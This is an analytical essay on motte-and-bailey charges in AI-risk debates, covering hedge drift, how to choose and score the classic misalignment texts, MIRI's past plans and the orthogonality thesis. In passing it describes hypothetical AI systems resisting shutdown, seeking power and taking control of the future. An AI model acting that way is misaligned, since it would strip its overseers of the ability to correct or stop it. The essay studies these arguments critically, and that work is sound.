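A crowd can be misleading. Suppose a doctrine has 100 public defenders. Forty of them, like Sotala's group B, make only the bold claim that a disaster will happen by 2020. Fifty, like his group A, make only the cautious claim that a disaster is possible. The other ten, like group C, make the bold claim until someone challenges it.

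Suppose a journalist surveys the field in 2019 and hears 50 people make the bold claim and 50 make the cautious one. Then 2020 passes without a disaster. Of the 50 people who made the bold claim, 40 fall silent and 10 switch to the cautious claim. In 2021 the journalist hears 60 people make the cautious claim and nobody make the bold one. She could easily conclude that the whole group has retreated, but only 10 of the 60 have changed what they say, and the other 50 were already making the cautious claim in 2019.

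The same totals could also result from a much bigger shift. Suppose that all 50 bold speakers had turned cautious, while 40 of the original cautious speakers had lost interest and left. The journalist would again hear 60 cautious speakers, but 50 of them would have switched. Given her two counts, anywhere from 10 to 50 speakers could have switched. If newcomers can join, the number could even be zero, because ten new cautious speakers could have arrived as all the bold ones fell silent.

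To tell these cases apart, she would need a list of defenders and dated statements from each of them, made before and after the miss. She would have to draw the list from texts of 2019 or earlier, because a list of people still talking in 2021 would leave out the forty. For each person who moved, she should look up how they now describe the old forecast. "I was wrong" is an open revision, and "I never said that" is a retreat. Some people who moved may be neither candid nor cynical. One commenter on Sotala's post admitted to switching positions internally without meaning to, after accepting an argument about consciousness while still feeling the intuition it contradicts.

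She should also check again in 2023. If the forty have set a new date for the disaster without a new argument, the doctrine works just like Shackel's castle, even though ninety of its hundred defenders have never changed their position. Shackel's reply fits this case best. None of the ninety meets all four conditions for a motte-and-bailey charge, but the bold claim has survived a failed forecast because respectable people were defending a different claim under the same name.

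The journalist also counted speakers without considering how many readers each one had. If each of the fifty bold speakers had 9,000 readers in 2019 and each of the fifty cautious speakers had 1,000, then nine-tenths of the doctrine's readership came to it through a bold speaker. Someone who remembers a confident prediction of disaster remembers correctly. A cautious speaker can truthfully tell her, "I never predicted that", but if he says "None of us ever predicted that", he is wrong about the fifty bold speakers. So a person who never made the bold claim can still wrongly deny that it was made. Stanley Fish risked the same error in the Sokal affair when he explained what "sociologists of science say", because he was answering for a whole field.

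Because the forty are silent, people who discover the doctrine in 2021 meet only the sixty defenders, most of whom never made a failed forecast, and may trust the doctrine more than they should. Anyone who judges the doctrine's record should count the forty's failure, but that failure is no reason to call the fifty evasive.

### How qualifications get lost

Some people make a bold claim by repeating a careful author's claim without its qualifications. Raemon's *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* (2025) quotes an older LessWrong post that calls this "hedge drift". For example, a scientist reports that one thing slightly reduces another under certain assumptions. Other people repeat the finding, first without the assumptions and then without the "slightly". Thousands of people end up believing a bold claim that the scientist never believed.

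Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, measured this in experiments with more than 5,000 people. Participants heard a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on, with a bonus for doing so faithfully. Other people listened to either the original or one of the retellings, then reported what they thought the forecast was and how reliable it seemed. The retellings lost 34% of the information about what the forecast was and 91% of the information about its reliability. The speakers could recall whether the forecast was reliable when the researchers asked, but it hadn't come to mind while they were talking. The difference between the two losses disappeared when the recording screen displayed a reminder to mention both the forecast and its reliability.

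This is good evidence that people drop a "perhaps" after a single retelling. It is weaker evidence that claims grow bolder in general, because listeners also found well-supported forecasts less reliable at second hand, and extreme forecasts less extreme. Retelling will tend to make a hedged claim sound more certain than its author meant, but it may make a well-supported claim sound more doubtful. The forecasts were also about the economy, and the speakers could earn money by being accurate, whereas people arguing about the end of the world on social media have other incentives.

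A critic should trace a bold claim to its source before deciding who has retreated. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had misreported how its forecasts had changed. The forecasters asked readers not to assume that articles in the *Guardian* and elsewhere reflected anything they had written or believed. One mistake was to compare an old mode with a new median. The mode is the year in which the forecaster thinks an event is most likely to happen, and the median is the year by which the forecaster gives it an even chance of having happened. Someone can think 2027 is the likeliest year and still have a median of 2030, if the remaining probability is spread over many later years. A reporter who compares a forecaster's old mode with their new median may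 therefore find a delay where there was none, or exaggerate a real one. The forecasters admitted that they had made this mistake easier by not reporting their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

Some authors may not mind such mistakes. The post that Raemon quotes points out that an author who would like the bold version to spread can write a careful version and leave the rest to other people. This is safer than making both claims personally, because nobody can catch the author switching between them. The post also argues that even innocent authors should expect their hedges to disappear, and that an author who could easily prevent this and doesn't bother comes close to dishonesty. But preventing it may not be easy. In the experiment, the reminder went to the people doing the retelling, whom an author usually can't reach. An author can put the main qualification in the title,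 but if only careful authors do this, journalists may pass over their work for something more exciting.

### Simple statements about superintelligence

Campaigners want statements short enough for millions of people to agree with, which leaves little room for qualifications. Raemon, who believes the world is in serious danger from AI, wrote the post because he thought critics had a reasonable worry about such statements. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Readers who accept this claim may suspect that someone will soon tell them they have also accepted Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about the problem, or an opaque system of regulation that stifles technology without making anyone safer.

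The policy writer Dean Ball made a similar objection to the superintelligence statement. He saw it as a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly over the technology, and thought it "counterproductive" to create a false appearance of consensus for a policy that he considers radical and dangerous. He expected campaigners to win agreement to one proposal and then use it to support another, which is closer to what Shackel calls "Motte, therefore Bailey" than to a retreat. A commenter on the post made the same point about some of Raemon's own examples, in which the bold claim is supposed to *follow* from the cautious one and nobody pretends that the two are the same. The statement does call for a prohibition, so it was fair for Ball to ask who would enforce it. But its wording doesn't require a global monopoly, so a signer can consistently prefer national laws.

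Raemon mainly advises people to say openly what larger aim a simple statement serves. He rejects both letting the stretching happen and avoiding any statement that people could stretch. He thinks MIRI has mostly been open in this way, for example by saying that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres, and that other groups have not always been so open. He also asks people who agree with a simple statement but fear where it will lead to give its organisers some slack, within limits.

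This is good advice because it makes later charges easier to settle. If the organisers announce at the start that they also want an international treaty, nobody can later accuse them of hiding it, and the organisers can't deny having asked for it. But some people who would have signed the short sentence will refuse once they hear the rest.

One commenter argued that "some mild motte-and-bailey" might be part of the wisest strategy available. In the commenter's example, a television broadcast says that people the audience admires think nobody should build superintelligence, and also says that a rogue superintelligence might kill us all. The broadcast wouldn't explain that some of those people don't believe the second message, but the commenter opposed saying outright that they do.

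But the broadcast is meant to work by giving viewers a false belief about what the admired people think, so it differs from a lie only in technique. It is also a poor way to get what Raemon wants. He thinks humanity will have to do some fairly subtle things to survive, and that a few dozen political and business leaders will need a clear and lasting understanding of why. A coalition whose members misunderstand each other may break up when it has to write a law. Still, the proposal was one comment under one post. A critic who quoted it as the strategy of everyone who worries about AI would be attacking a weak man and treating many people as if they held one view.

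### What careful authors owe

Authors are responsible first for their own words, even when someone else offers to excuse them. In *Authors Have a Responsibility to Communicate Clearly*, Alex Turner (2025) describes showing a friend a passage by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues about reinforcement learning, in which developers train an AI by rewarding it for good results. The passage said that a trained agent keeps trying to maximise the rewards it anticipates, which Turner thinks is false. The friend replied that the language was sloppy and that the authors meant only that the agent earns high reward *during* training. The friend supplied this more cautious claim, and the authors themselves had not retreated to it.

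Turner considers such reinterpretations harmful because readers act on what they read, not on what the author meant. He once believed something similar himself and spent thousands of hours of his PhD proving theorems about agents that maximise reward, work he now considers misguided. He wants authors who miscommunicated to clarify what they meant without blaming the reader, and readers to stop inventing better claims on an author's behalf.

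A commenter thought this too strict and gave a counterexample. Alice says that BIC makes only black pens. Bob tells her that he has a packet of blue ones in his desk drawer, but the drawer turns out to be empty and the pens are on the kitchen table. Bob was wrong about the drawer, but the pens still disprove Alice's claim. The commenter suggested that a correction is harmless if the new claim supports the original conclusion just as well. The friend's rescue fails that test. Bengio and colleagues were arguing that the current way of building AI can't reasonably be made safe, and an agent's high score in training is much weaker evidence for this than a lasting desire for reward would be.

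It is harder to say what authors owe when other people overstate their views. They can't correct every stranger, and nobody in any field does. But they can answer when someone asks. A commenter on Sotala's post expected a reasonable member of a group to admit, at least when challenged, that other members are saying crazy things, instead of glossing over it for the sake of solidarity. Another commenter, Viliam, proposed testing people who insist that their group doesn't believe some claim by asking whether they would post on the group's own forum that the claim is false. Someone who will say so only in private, to critics, gives grounds for suspicion.

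The test is fair if the group has a forum and the person has some standing there. It is less fair to a junior researcher who would have to contradict the people who decide her funding, and her silence is poor evidence of what she believes.

People who profit from the overstatement or speak for the organisation behind it have a greater responsibility to address it. In another scene in *Mob and Bailey*, a university official complains to Bob, now vice-president of the Tautology Club, about Bella, the club's president, who has interrupted a class to spray-paint the club's slogan on a professor's chest. Bob replies by listing the club's well-behaved members. Everything he says may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint. An ordinary member could have said that Bella's conduct had nothing to do with him, but Bob speaks for the club. Similarly, an institute that uses a frightening headline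 about its research to raise money should correct the headline without waiting for a critic to ask.

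## Which texts should count as the classic theory

Judging whether the classic theory of AI misalignment failed or succeeded requires deciding which texts state it. Critics and defenders usually make this choice without saying so, though it can reverse their conclusion. Some use the founder's own texts, while others use the latest, the most careful or the most widely read text. A critic could also choose the texts that influenced funding and careers, or judge each author separately instead of looking for a shared canon.

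### Old posts or a new book

Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work in the economy. Finding no unifying text, they turned to Yudkowsky, the field's central figure, and treated his 2025 book with Soares as the nearest thing to a canonical case. Collier, who had reviewed the book two months earlier, thinks it is less coherent than Yudkowsky's earlier writing and advises anyone who wants "the real argument" to read his old blog posts instead.

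According to Collier, Yudkowsky set out the basic story mostly between 2005 and 2008, and the first two-thirds of the 2025 book tell roughly the same one. A critic who only wants to know his conclusions can therefore use either the old posts or the book. But the book can't show whether Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw language models, which already existed when it was published. Barnett and colleagues complain that the two men didn't foresee them and have since maintained that their theories were compatible with the new evidence all along. This is a complaint about the old texts, yet the essay quotes none of them. It leaves open whether the two men are reinterpreting their old claims or whether those claims were always vague enough to fit anything, on the grounds that the result is the same. The difference matters for a motte-and-bailey charge, because only reinterpretation would be a retreat,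 and telling which happened requires reading the old posts.

Using the latest text favors authors who have changed their minds, since it drops whatever they no longer claim. That makes sense for a reader deciding whether to believe the book, but not for one checking a track record. The rule can also put authors at a disadvantage, because a popular book leaves things out. Collier objected that systems trained on human writing may have picked up human values from it, and a MIRI employee answered that the book's large online supplement covers this at length. Barnett and colleagues drew on the supplement for what they considered the authors' closest approach to empirical evidence. So even critics who agree to judge "the book" may be judging different texts.

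Someone who prefers Yudkowsky's early writing has to decide where it starts. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes forecasts he made around 2000. ("Grey goo" is a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that consumes everything.) He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving, expected a nanotechnology war before 2015, and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself into a superintelligence. In 2000 he forecast that he and his colleagues would build a friendly AI, meaning one safe for humans, in five to twenty years, and probably in eight to ten.

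These forecasts failed, but they weren't based on the classic theory. When Yudkowsky made them, he wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence and didn't yet believe it was dangerous by default. A critic can fairly hold them against him as a forecaster, but not against the theory.

Yudkowsky's texts also leave out the views of everybody who disagreed with him. Collier thinks most people in AI safety probably chose the field because of him, in one way or another, but she also reports that most of its researchers have important disagreements with MIRI. Treating his posts as the classic theory would attribute to those researchers claims they reject.

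### Careful texts and reconstructed ones

Academic philosophers prefer scholarly texts. When Bales and colleagues set out the worry that AI systems will seek power, they cite Omohundro's paper, Bostrom's 2012 article and 2014 book, a 2008 work by Yudkowsky, and a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. They advise readers to treat the arguments "as aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". Although they use Yudkowsky's 2008 work as a source for the theory, they treat something he wrote in 2023 as an outlier, an example of the views of a "small but vocal" group who think extinction is the default outcome.

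Judging the theory by its most plausible version is the right way to find out whether the argument is good, since refuting a sloppy version teaches little. But it is a poor way to check the theory's track record, because an argument written to be plausible is compatible with almost any outcome, and philosophers who restate an old theory after ChatGPT's release can leave out the parts that now look wrong. The rule also favours academic authors and excludes the posts that many believers learned from.

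Ben Garfinkel, another critic of the classic arguments, has worked mainly from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This is a sensible compromise, because the book is careful and widely read, has one author and one date, and states conclusions that a critic can quote. But people who came to the theory through LessWrong may never have read it, and like any long book, it states some claims more boldly than others.

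A sceptic writing in November 2025 traced the theory back further, arguing that the Yudkowsky and Soares book and the scenario AI 2027 both rest on a chain of claims that Good began in 1965 and Bostrom completed in 2014. The chain runs from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and the sceptic tested each link against what happened from 2023 to 2025. Setting out the chain shows which claims the conclusion needs. But a link fails this test only if someone had said it should be visible by 2025, so the critic still has to find a text that gives a date for it.

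Grace went furthest from the texts. She built her version of the argument from "countless conversations in the AI risk community, and various reading", and told readers that it was no literature review. In her version:

1. Superhuman AI systems, if people build them, are likely to be goal-directed.
2. Their goals will probably lead to outcomes about as bad, for humans, as an empty universe.
3. Such systems could take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

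She was open about the method's limits and acknowledged that writings she hadn't read might already fill the gaps she found.

Grace's reconstruction probably comes closer than any single text to what people in the field believed in 2022, so it is a good target for someone who wants to change their minds. But nobody can use it to score a prediction, because no one had published it before 2022 and it has no author who could have retreated from it. It also blends old and new arguments. Step 3 works with either a slow or a fast takeover, so a critic who relied on her version would not learn how much weight earlier authors had put on speed.

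### Popular texts and influential ones

If the complaint is that the public was misled, the texts that matter are the ones the public saw. This rule tends to favour critics, because bold claims spread easily. Its results also change with readership: Arbital's neglected alignment pages would get almost no weight in a survey of 2017 but more in one today, now that they are on LessWrong. MIRI said in its December 2025 fundraising appeal that millions of people had watched interviews and appearances by Yudkowsky or Soares. If those viewers outnumber the readers of their book, a critic who chooses sources by audience size should assess the interviews instead.

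Influence is different from popularity, because one talk to the right person can matter more than a bestseller. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, who has argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, cites an article about Shane Legg. According to the article, Legg first met the idea of artificial general intelligence in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Judged by its effect on money and careers, that talk may be among the most important things Yudkowsky produced. But a commenter on the post pointed out that Yudkowsky didn't yet believe in the danger when he gave it. Choosing texts strictly by influence would therefore put a talk that contradicts the theory near the top of the theory's canon.

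It is also hard to show what influenced anyone's decisions. Wei Dai argues that MIRI's plan to build a superintelligence predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join a race. The commenter doubted this, guessing that DeepMind's founders had expected MIRI to fail and so had no reason to try to beat it. He thought MIRI's loud warnings were more likely than its plan to have sped things up. To settle this, someone would have to ask the founders and funders what they had read and what they would have done if they hadn't read it.

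Still, the rule covers a case that the others leave out. If a donor gave money because of a confident blog post, she should be able to assess the claim made in that post, even if a more cautious article came out in a journal.

### One author at a time

A critic can avoid the problem of defining a shared canon by judging only how well one person's views held up. The people who developed the classic theory disagreed with one another, so the same event can count for one and against another. In a transcribed conversation from late 2021, the researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how far GPT-3, an early large language model, supported Paul Christiano's views over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky replied that it was some evidence for a viewpoint close to Christiano's. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both written pages for Arbital, so a critic who scored Arbital as a whole would have averaged one's gain with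 the other's loss.

Colleagues can also reach the same conclusion with different degrees of confidence. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record kept by the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a member of MIRI remarked that Yudkowsky's probabilities were more concentrated on certain developments, while his own were more spread out. If one of those developments fails to occur, Yudkowsky should lose more credit than his colleague.

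Scoring each author separately is the only method that can support an accusation of retreat, because the same person must have made both claims. It tells us less about the doctrine, because it leaves out how people who believe different claims can shield one another from criticism. It also replaces the problem of choosing authors with that of choosing among each author's statements.

Garfinkel faced this problem in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, where he assessed Yudkowsky's record. He later explained in a comment that some years earlier he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the history of the field, and had come away thinking that the record was worse than he had realised. For the post, he used the examples that came to mind. He agreed that how he chose the examples matters for "judging how representative they are", and that the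 post hadn't described it.

Selective memory could greatly distort a reader's estimate of an author's accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose an author made 100 forecasts and 80 came true. Because misses are more memorable, a reader remembers half of the 20 misses but only one in eight of the 80 hits, which leaves her with ten of each. She will report in good faith that the author was right half the time. An admirer who remembered hits more readily than misses would overestimate the author's accuracy. Listing every forecast in a defined set of texts before scoring any of them prevents both errors.

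### How weights decide the verdict

Most people who judge the theory have several texts in mind and give some more weight than others. Suppose a bold text claims that every capable AI will resist being switched off, a cautious one claims that some will, and a mixed one makes the bold claim in one chapter and the cautious claim in another. If it turns out that some systems resist and most don't, the bold text scores 0, the cautious one 1 and the mixed one 0.5. A critic then scores the theory as a whole by multiplying each text's score by its weight and adding up the results.

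| Text | Score | Weight by readership | Weight by care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Cautious | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Theory as a whole** | | **0.2** | **0.8** |

A critic who weights the texts by readership concludes that the theory did badly, while a defender who weights them by care concludes that it did well, although both columns use the same facts. The mixed text adds 0.1 to the total either way, so the theory's score is 0.1 plus the weight of the cautious text. The score is above one half when that weight is above 0.4. Two people could agree on every quotation and observation and still disagree about how much weight the cautious text should get.

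The choice of weights matters less when the texts have similar scores. If the bold text had scored 0.4, the cautious one 0.6 and the mixed one 0.5, the same two sets of weights would have given 0.44 and 0.56, a difference too small to matter much. A critic should therefore publish each text's score before combining them, so that readers can see how much the verdict depends on the weights.

The example is too favourable to the cautious text in one respect. If every system had resisted, "some will" would still have been true, so its author took less risk than the bold author did. Forecasters deal with this by asking for probabilities and penalising the squared error, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose the bold author gives an event a 95% chance and the cautious author gives it 50%. If it doesn't happen, the bold author's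 penalty is 0.95², or about 0.90, and the cautious author's is 0.25. If it does happen, the bold author's penalty is only 0.0025, while the cautious author's is still 0.25, so this rule penalises caution too. But the classic texts mostly use words such as "could" and "by default", and a critic who turns those into percentages is supplying part of the forecast himself.

The right weight for each text depends on the reader's purpose. Someone deciding whether to believe the argument today should read the most careful version of it, and someone deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky's next forecast should look at his own record. A complaint that campaigners misled the public should rest on what the public read or watched. Nobody should switch to a different set of texts partway through an argument. A defender who credits the theory with foresight because of blog posts from 2005, and then points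 to a journal article when those posts turn out wrong, is using a motte-and-bailey. Critics cheat in the same way when they count a blog post's errors against the theory but refuse to credit what the same post got right.

### Parables, edits and later notes

Even after choosing a text, a critic may struggle to find a claim in it. Barnett and colleagues counted the words in the 2025 book's chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals. They found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching the Earth, and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, Galvanic, that trains an AI called Mink. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI named Sable.

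A story commits its author to very little unless the author states the moral. Omohundro shouldn't lose credit because no chess robot has copied itself to other machines, nor should Yudkowsky and Soares gain it if some detail of their Sable story comes true. But their book also makes plain claims. Barnett and colleagues themselves quote one, that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Readers should score that claim, using the stories as a guide to what Yudkowsky and Soares meant.

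Web pages pose a different problem because their authors can change them. In June 2015, Yudkowsky created Arbital's page on "task-directed AGI", an AI that carries out limited jobs instead of running the world. The page's last recorded update was in March 2017, so a reader who quotes it as his view in 2015 may be quoting a sentence added as late as 2017. Readers can avoid this by using the page's edit history or an archived copy from the right year.

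Wei Dai's post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* shows how an edit can change the claim in dispute. He originally wrote that MIRI's plan in about 2013 was for a friendly AI that would "take over the world" to make existential catastrophes less likely. After other users objected, he changed this to a "world-altering" friendly AI and recorded the old wording and the reason for the change in a footnote. Without the footnote, new readers would find commenters arguing about a phrase that no longer appeared in the post.

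A note that an author adds to an old text needs similar care. Yudkowsky, for example, later added one to his 2007 post *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explaining what the post had been about. The note is good evidence of how he reads the post now, and it may also be correct about what the post originally meant. But readers in 2007 didn't have the note, so it can't show how they understood the post.

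### Talks, papers and the argument over MIRI's plan

The dispute over Wei Dai's wording was about history, and it mattered because a group's plans can reveal beliefs that its members hedge in their papers. A small team would hardly plan to build a world-altering machine unless it thought one project could get far ahead of all the others. So if MIRI had such a plan, its members were relying on that bold claim, whatever they wrote in their papers.

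People who had been close to MIRI remembered the plan differently. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade. He recalled that MIRI aimed to make technical progress on alignment, create a public field of research, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered conversations about "pivotal acts", meaning interventions large enough to end the danger from other people's AI, such as melting all the world's most powerful AI chips. She pointed to two Arbital pages, which Habryka read as advice to whoever might end up building such a system, not as a statement of what MIRI intended. They then disagreed about what Taylor had implied a few comments earlier, even though both could reread what she had written.

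Another commenter cited a video of Yudkowsky posted online in 2011. In it he explains that his job is to work out how to build a friendly AI and then to build one. "Someone has to do it," he says. "'Someone' is us." In a paper, however, he had written that he did not "assign strong confidence" to the idea that friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence, and that he might switch jobs if a better route appeared. The talk sounds much bolder than the paper. People simplify when they speak, so there is reason to give the paper more weight as a statement of the theory. But the talk is better evidence of what a listener considering a donation would have taken from it. The date of the talk is also uncertain, because the commenter knew when the video was posted but not when it was recorded.

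The strongest evidence of MIRI's plans in 2013 is its by-laws, which it rewrote early that year. The new mission had four parts: to do research, to raise awareness, to advise people and, "as necessary", to build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, called the wording a compromise between himself and Yudkowsky. He hoped MIRI would never need to build the machine, but added that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" doing so. Habryka had remembered the first three parts of the mission and Wei Dai the fourth. Wei Dai was right that building a friendly AI was a live plan in 2013, though "take over the world" was his own phrase, as his critics said.

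Habryka reread some of the old discussions and became more convinced that people had argued for just building the thing. Another participant had believed for years that Yudkowsky favoured putting human enhancement first, and was surprised to learn that he had once written against it. Wei Dai said that something everyone on LessWrong knew twelve years ago "now requires hard-to-find evidence to establish".

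For four or five years MIRI kept most of its research confidential by default, so critics can't judge what its staff believed in that period from what they published. Defenders sometimes suggest that Yudkowsky might have stayed quiet about promising AI techniques to avoid encouraging anyone to pursue them. That may be true, but he can't claim credit for a prediction that nobody saw. He could have published a hash of the prediction, a short code computed from the text that would have let him prove later what he had written without revealing it at the time.

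### A memory that its owner checked

Yarrow Bouchard, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky on the EA Forum, asked in a December 2025 comment on MIRI's fundraising appeal when and why he had changed his mind about deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks that produced today's language models. She recalled him telling a Facebook group as late as 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for reasoning, was the more likely route to general intelligence. If she is right, he still favored hand-built systems well after deep learning took off, then applied the same conclusions to deep learning without explanation.

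A MIRI employee replied that, for as long as he had known Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky had been fairly agnostic about how people would build advanced AI, and that the question had never been central to Yudkowsky's case. The employee was also relying on memory, and he said he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky with authority.

The documents don't fit either memory very well. In a 2008 post, *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, Yudkowsky harshly criticised the hype around neural networks, and in the comments he said that he was no fan of them. But he also wrote that traditional symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. One commenter pointed out that many techniques lie between deep learning and symbolic AI, so someone can be sceptical of both. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded in 2013, a participant said that the fastest route to general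 AI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which he contrasted with what one would design with safety in mind from the start. Someone who holds that view can work on hand-designed systems while expecting other people to succeed with machine learning, and an observer who sees only the work could easily misremember it as a forecast about which approach would succeed.

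When another user doubted her account, Bouchard at first stood by it. In a separate comment she wrote that she remembered the exchange "so vividly", partly because she had been involved in it. But she dated it to 2015 or 2016 in one place and to around 2017 in another. She then found the old Facebook comments, and on 18 January 2026 she added a note to each of her posts on the subject, saying that she had misremembered "some important details" and asking readers to treat her account as unreliable. In at least one post she also struck through the old recollection but left it legible, so that anyone who had relied on it could see what she was withdrawing.

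## Orthogonality: from "possible" to "likely"

In 2022 Sasha Cooper, in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accused effective altruists of using the orthogonality thesis as a motte-and-bailey. Few critics have made the charge so clearly. Cooper wrote out one cautious claim and two bold ones, and named two papers whose wording had encouraged people to mix them up. The claims are roughly:

1. A highly intelligent machine *can* have almost any goal, so an AI won't necessarily be friendly to humans.
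2. The AI that people build *may* well be unfriendly. The chance is substantial, so caution is wise.
3. The AI that people build almost certainly *will* be unfriendly, because intelligence and goals are almost unrelated and very few goals are compatible with human survival.

Cooper calls the "can" claim the motte, the "may" claim the inner bailey and the "will" claim the outer bailey. Cooper thinks the "may" claim could well be true but needs its own evidence, and complains that people argue for "can" and then act as if they had established "may" or "will". This could lead donors to favour AI over other causes for a bad reason.

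### Why "can" doesn't lead to "will"

One example proves that something can happen, but how often it happens depends on how the cases arise. Ben Garfinkel illustrated this with aeroplanes in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Most possible ways of building a plane leave at least one window open. If a plane has 100 windows, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of open and closed windows, or about a million trillion trillion, and in only one of them is every window closed. Someone who picked a combination at random would almost never get a sealed plane, but factories routinely build them because engineers don't pick at random.

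So anyone who wants to get from "can" to "will" must also assume that people will arrive at an AI's goals by something like a random draw, or by a method that tends to miss the friendly ones. Assuming that intelligence and goals are unrelated isn't enough, and it isn't necessary either. If every AI were kind, you could learn nothing about an AI's goals from its intelligence, yet none would be dangerous. If stupid AIs were kind and clever ones hostile, intelligence and goals would be as closely related as possible, and the outcome would be terrible.

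The name of the thesis makes it easier to slide from "possible" to "likely". In geometry, two axes are orthogonal if they meet at right angles. A doctor who plots height on one axis and weight on the other can mark a point anywhere on the chart, but tall patients still tend to weigh more. In statistics, people often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and Cooper found this usage in the most popular answers on a statistics website. Read in the statistical sense, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals actually occur, rather than which are possible.

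Cooper also lists reasons why goals and intelligence might go together in practice. Cooper thinks perhaps the most important is that nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with, and will probably build one if it isn't vastly harder to build than any other kind. Developers might also prefer machines that perform limited services to machines that pursue a goal without limit. Or a machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some social feeling of its own. Cooper doesn't say how likely any of this is, only that an argument about what is possible can't rule it out.

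### What Bostrom and Omohundro wrote

In its main statement of the thesis, Bostrom's 2012 paper claims only that the pairings "could in principle" exist. A footnote adds that this is a point about logical possibility, and that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, including one that respects humans. Bostrom then describes ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers are competent, it will want what they meant it to want. If they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Both methods assume that an AI's goals are not a random draw.

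He was looser in other places. On the same page as the footnote, he refers to "the independence of intelligence and final goals" that the thesis implies, and a statistician would take "independence" to mean no relationship at all. In his conclusion he says that a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This is a claim about real engineering, so it gives some support to "may", but it doesn't support "will" without an account of why developers would settle for the easier machine. As Cooper notices, the claim also asserts a fairly strong, though not comforting, relationship between being an AI and having certain goals.

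His wording shifts in a similar way in his account of instrumental convergence. He introduces it by saying that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue certain means, but in the formal statement a few lines later he writes "many" intelligent agents.

Omohundro's 2008 paper is about means, too. In the abstract he says that certain drives "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". In the next sentence he defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Readers will think he was either predicting disaster whatever anyone does or asking engineers to be careful, depending on whether they remember only "of any design" or also "unless".

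Omohundro's talk at the conference where he presented the paper shows that he meant both, up to a point. He said that a chess robot would resist being turned off "unless" its makers designed it very carefully. He also listed three odd cases in which a system would want to change its own goals. In one, a machine adopts a desire for revenge and lets its rivals see it, so that they will be afraid to attack. But he called it "hopeless" to try to stop such systems from improving themselves, because they would treat every barrier as a problem to solve. His position was that systems will behave in these ways unless something prevents it, and he had much more faith in good design than in barriers. That is bolder than anything in Bostrom's statement of the orthogonality thesis, but it is a different claim, because a machine with a friendly goal would also have Omohundro's drives.

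### Where the "will" claim appears

The clearest examples Cooper found come from people summarising the theory for others. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes the scenario he associates with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which one AI designs better and better versions of itself. "Almost certainly," he writes, "its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims." A paper comparing spending on AI safety with spending on emergency food supplies calls the goals of such an AI "essentially arbitrary", and cites Bostrom's article for this. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, asked in an online comment why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to think we will be sampling from that part of it.

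Miles comes closest to the full "will" claim, because he states the random draw explicitly and asks his opponents to disprove it. An AI's aims could differ from humanity's, if humanity has any shared aims, without being hostile to them, so MacAskill's sentence is less damning than it looks. Cooper counts another example, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, as only half a case. Tarsney says there is "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, but adds only that training a very capable system doesn't *guarantee* that it will have any particular goals.

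The classic authors implied something similar when they wrote about "most" goals. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, remarked that most goals would set an agent against human interests. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel read out a longer example from a MIRI talk. The speaker argued that most powerful intelligences would radically rearrange their surroundings to suit their goals, and that this was bad news because most ways of rearranging a human body would kill the person. This is the same kind of reasoning as counting open windows. The speaker's conclusion is bad news for us only if the intelligences people build are typical of all possible ones.

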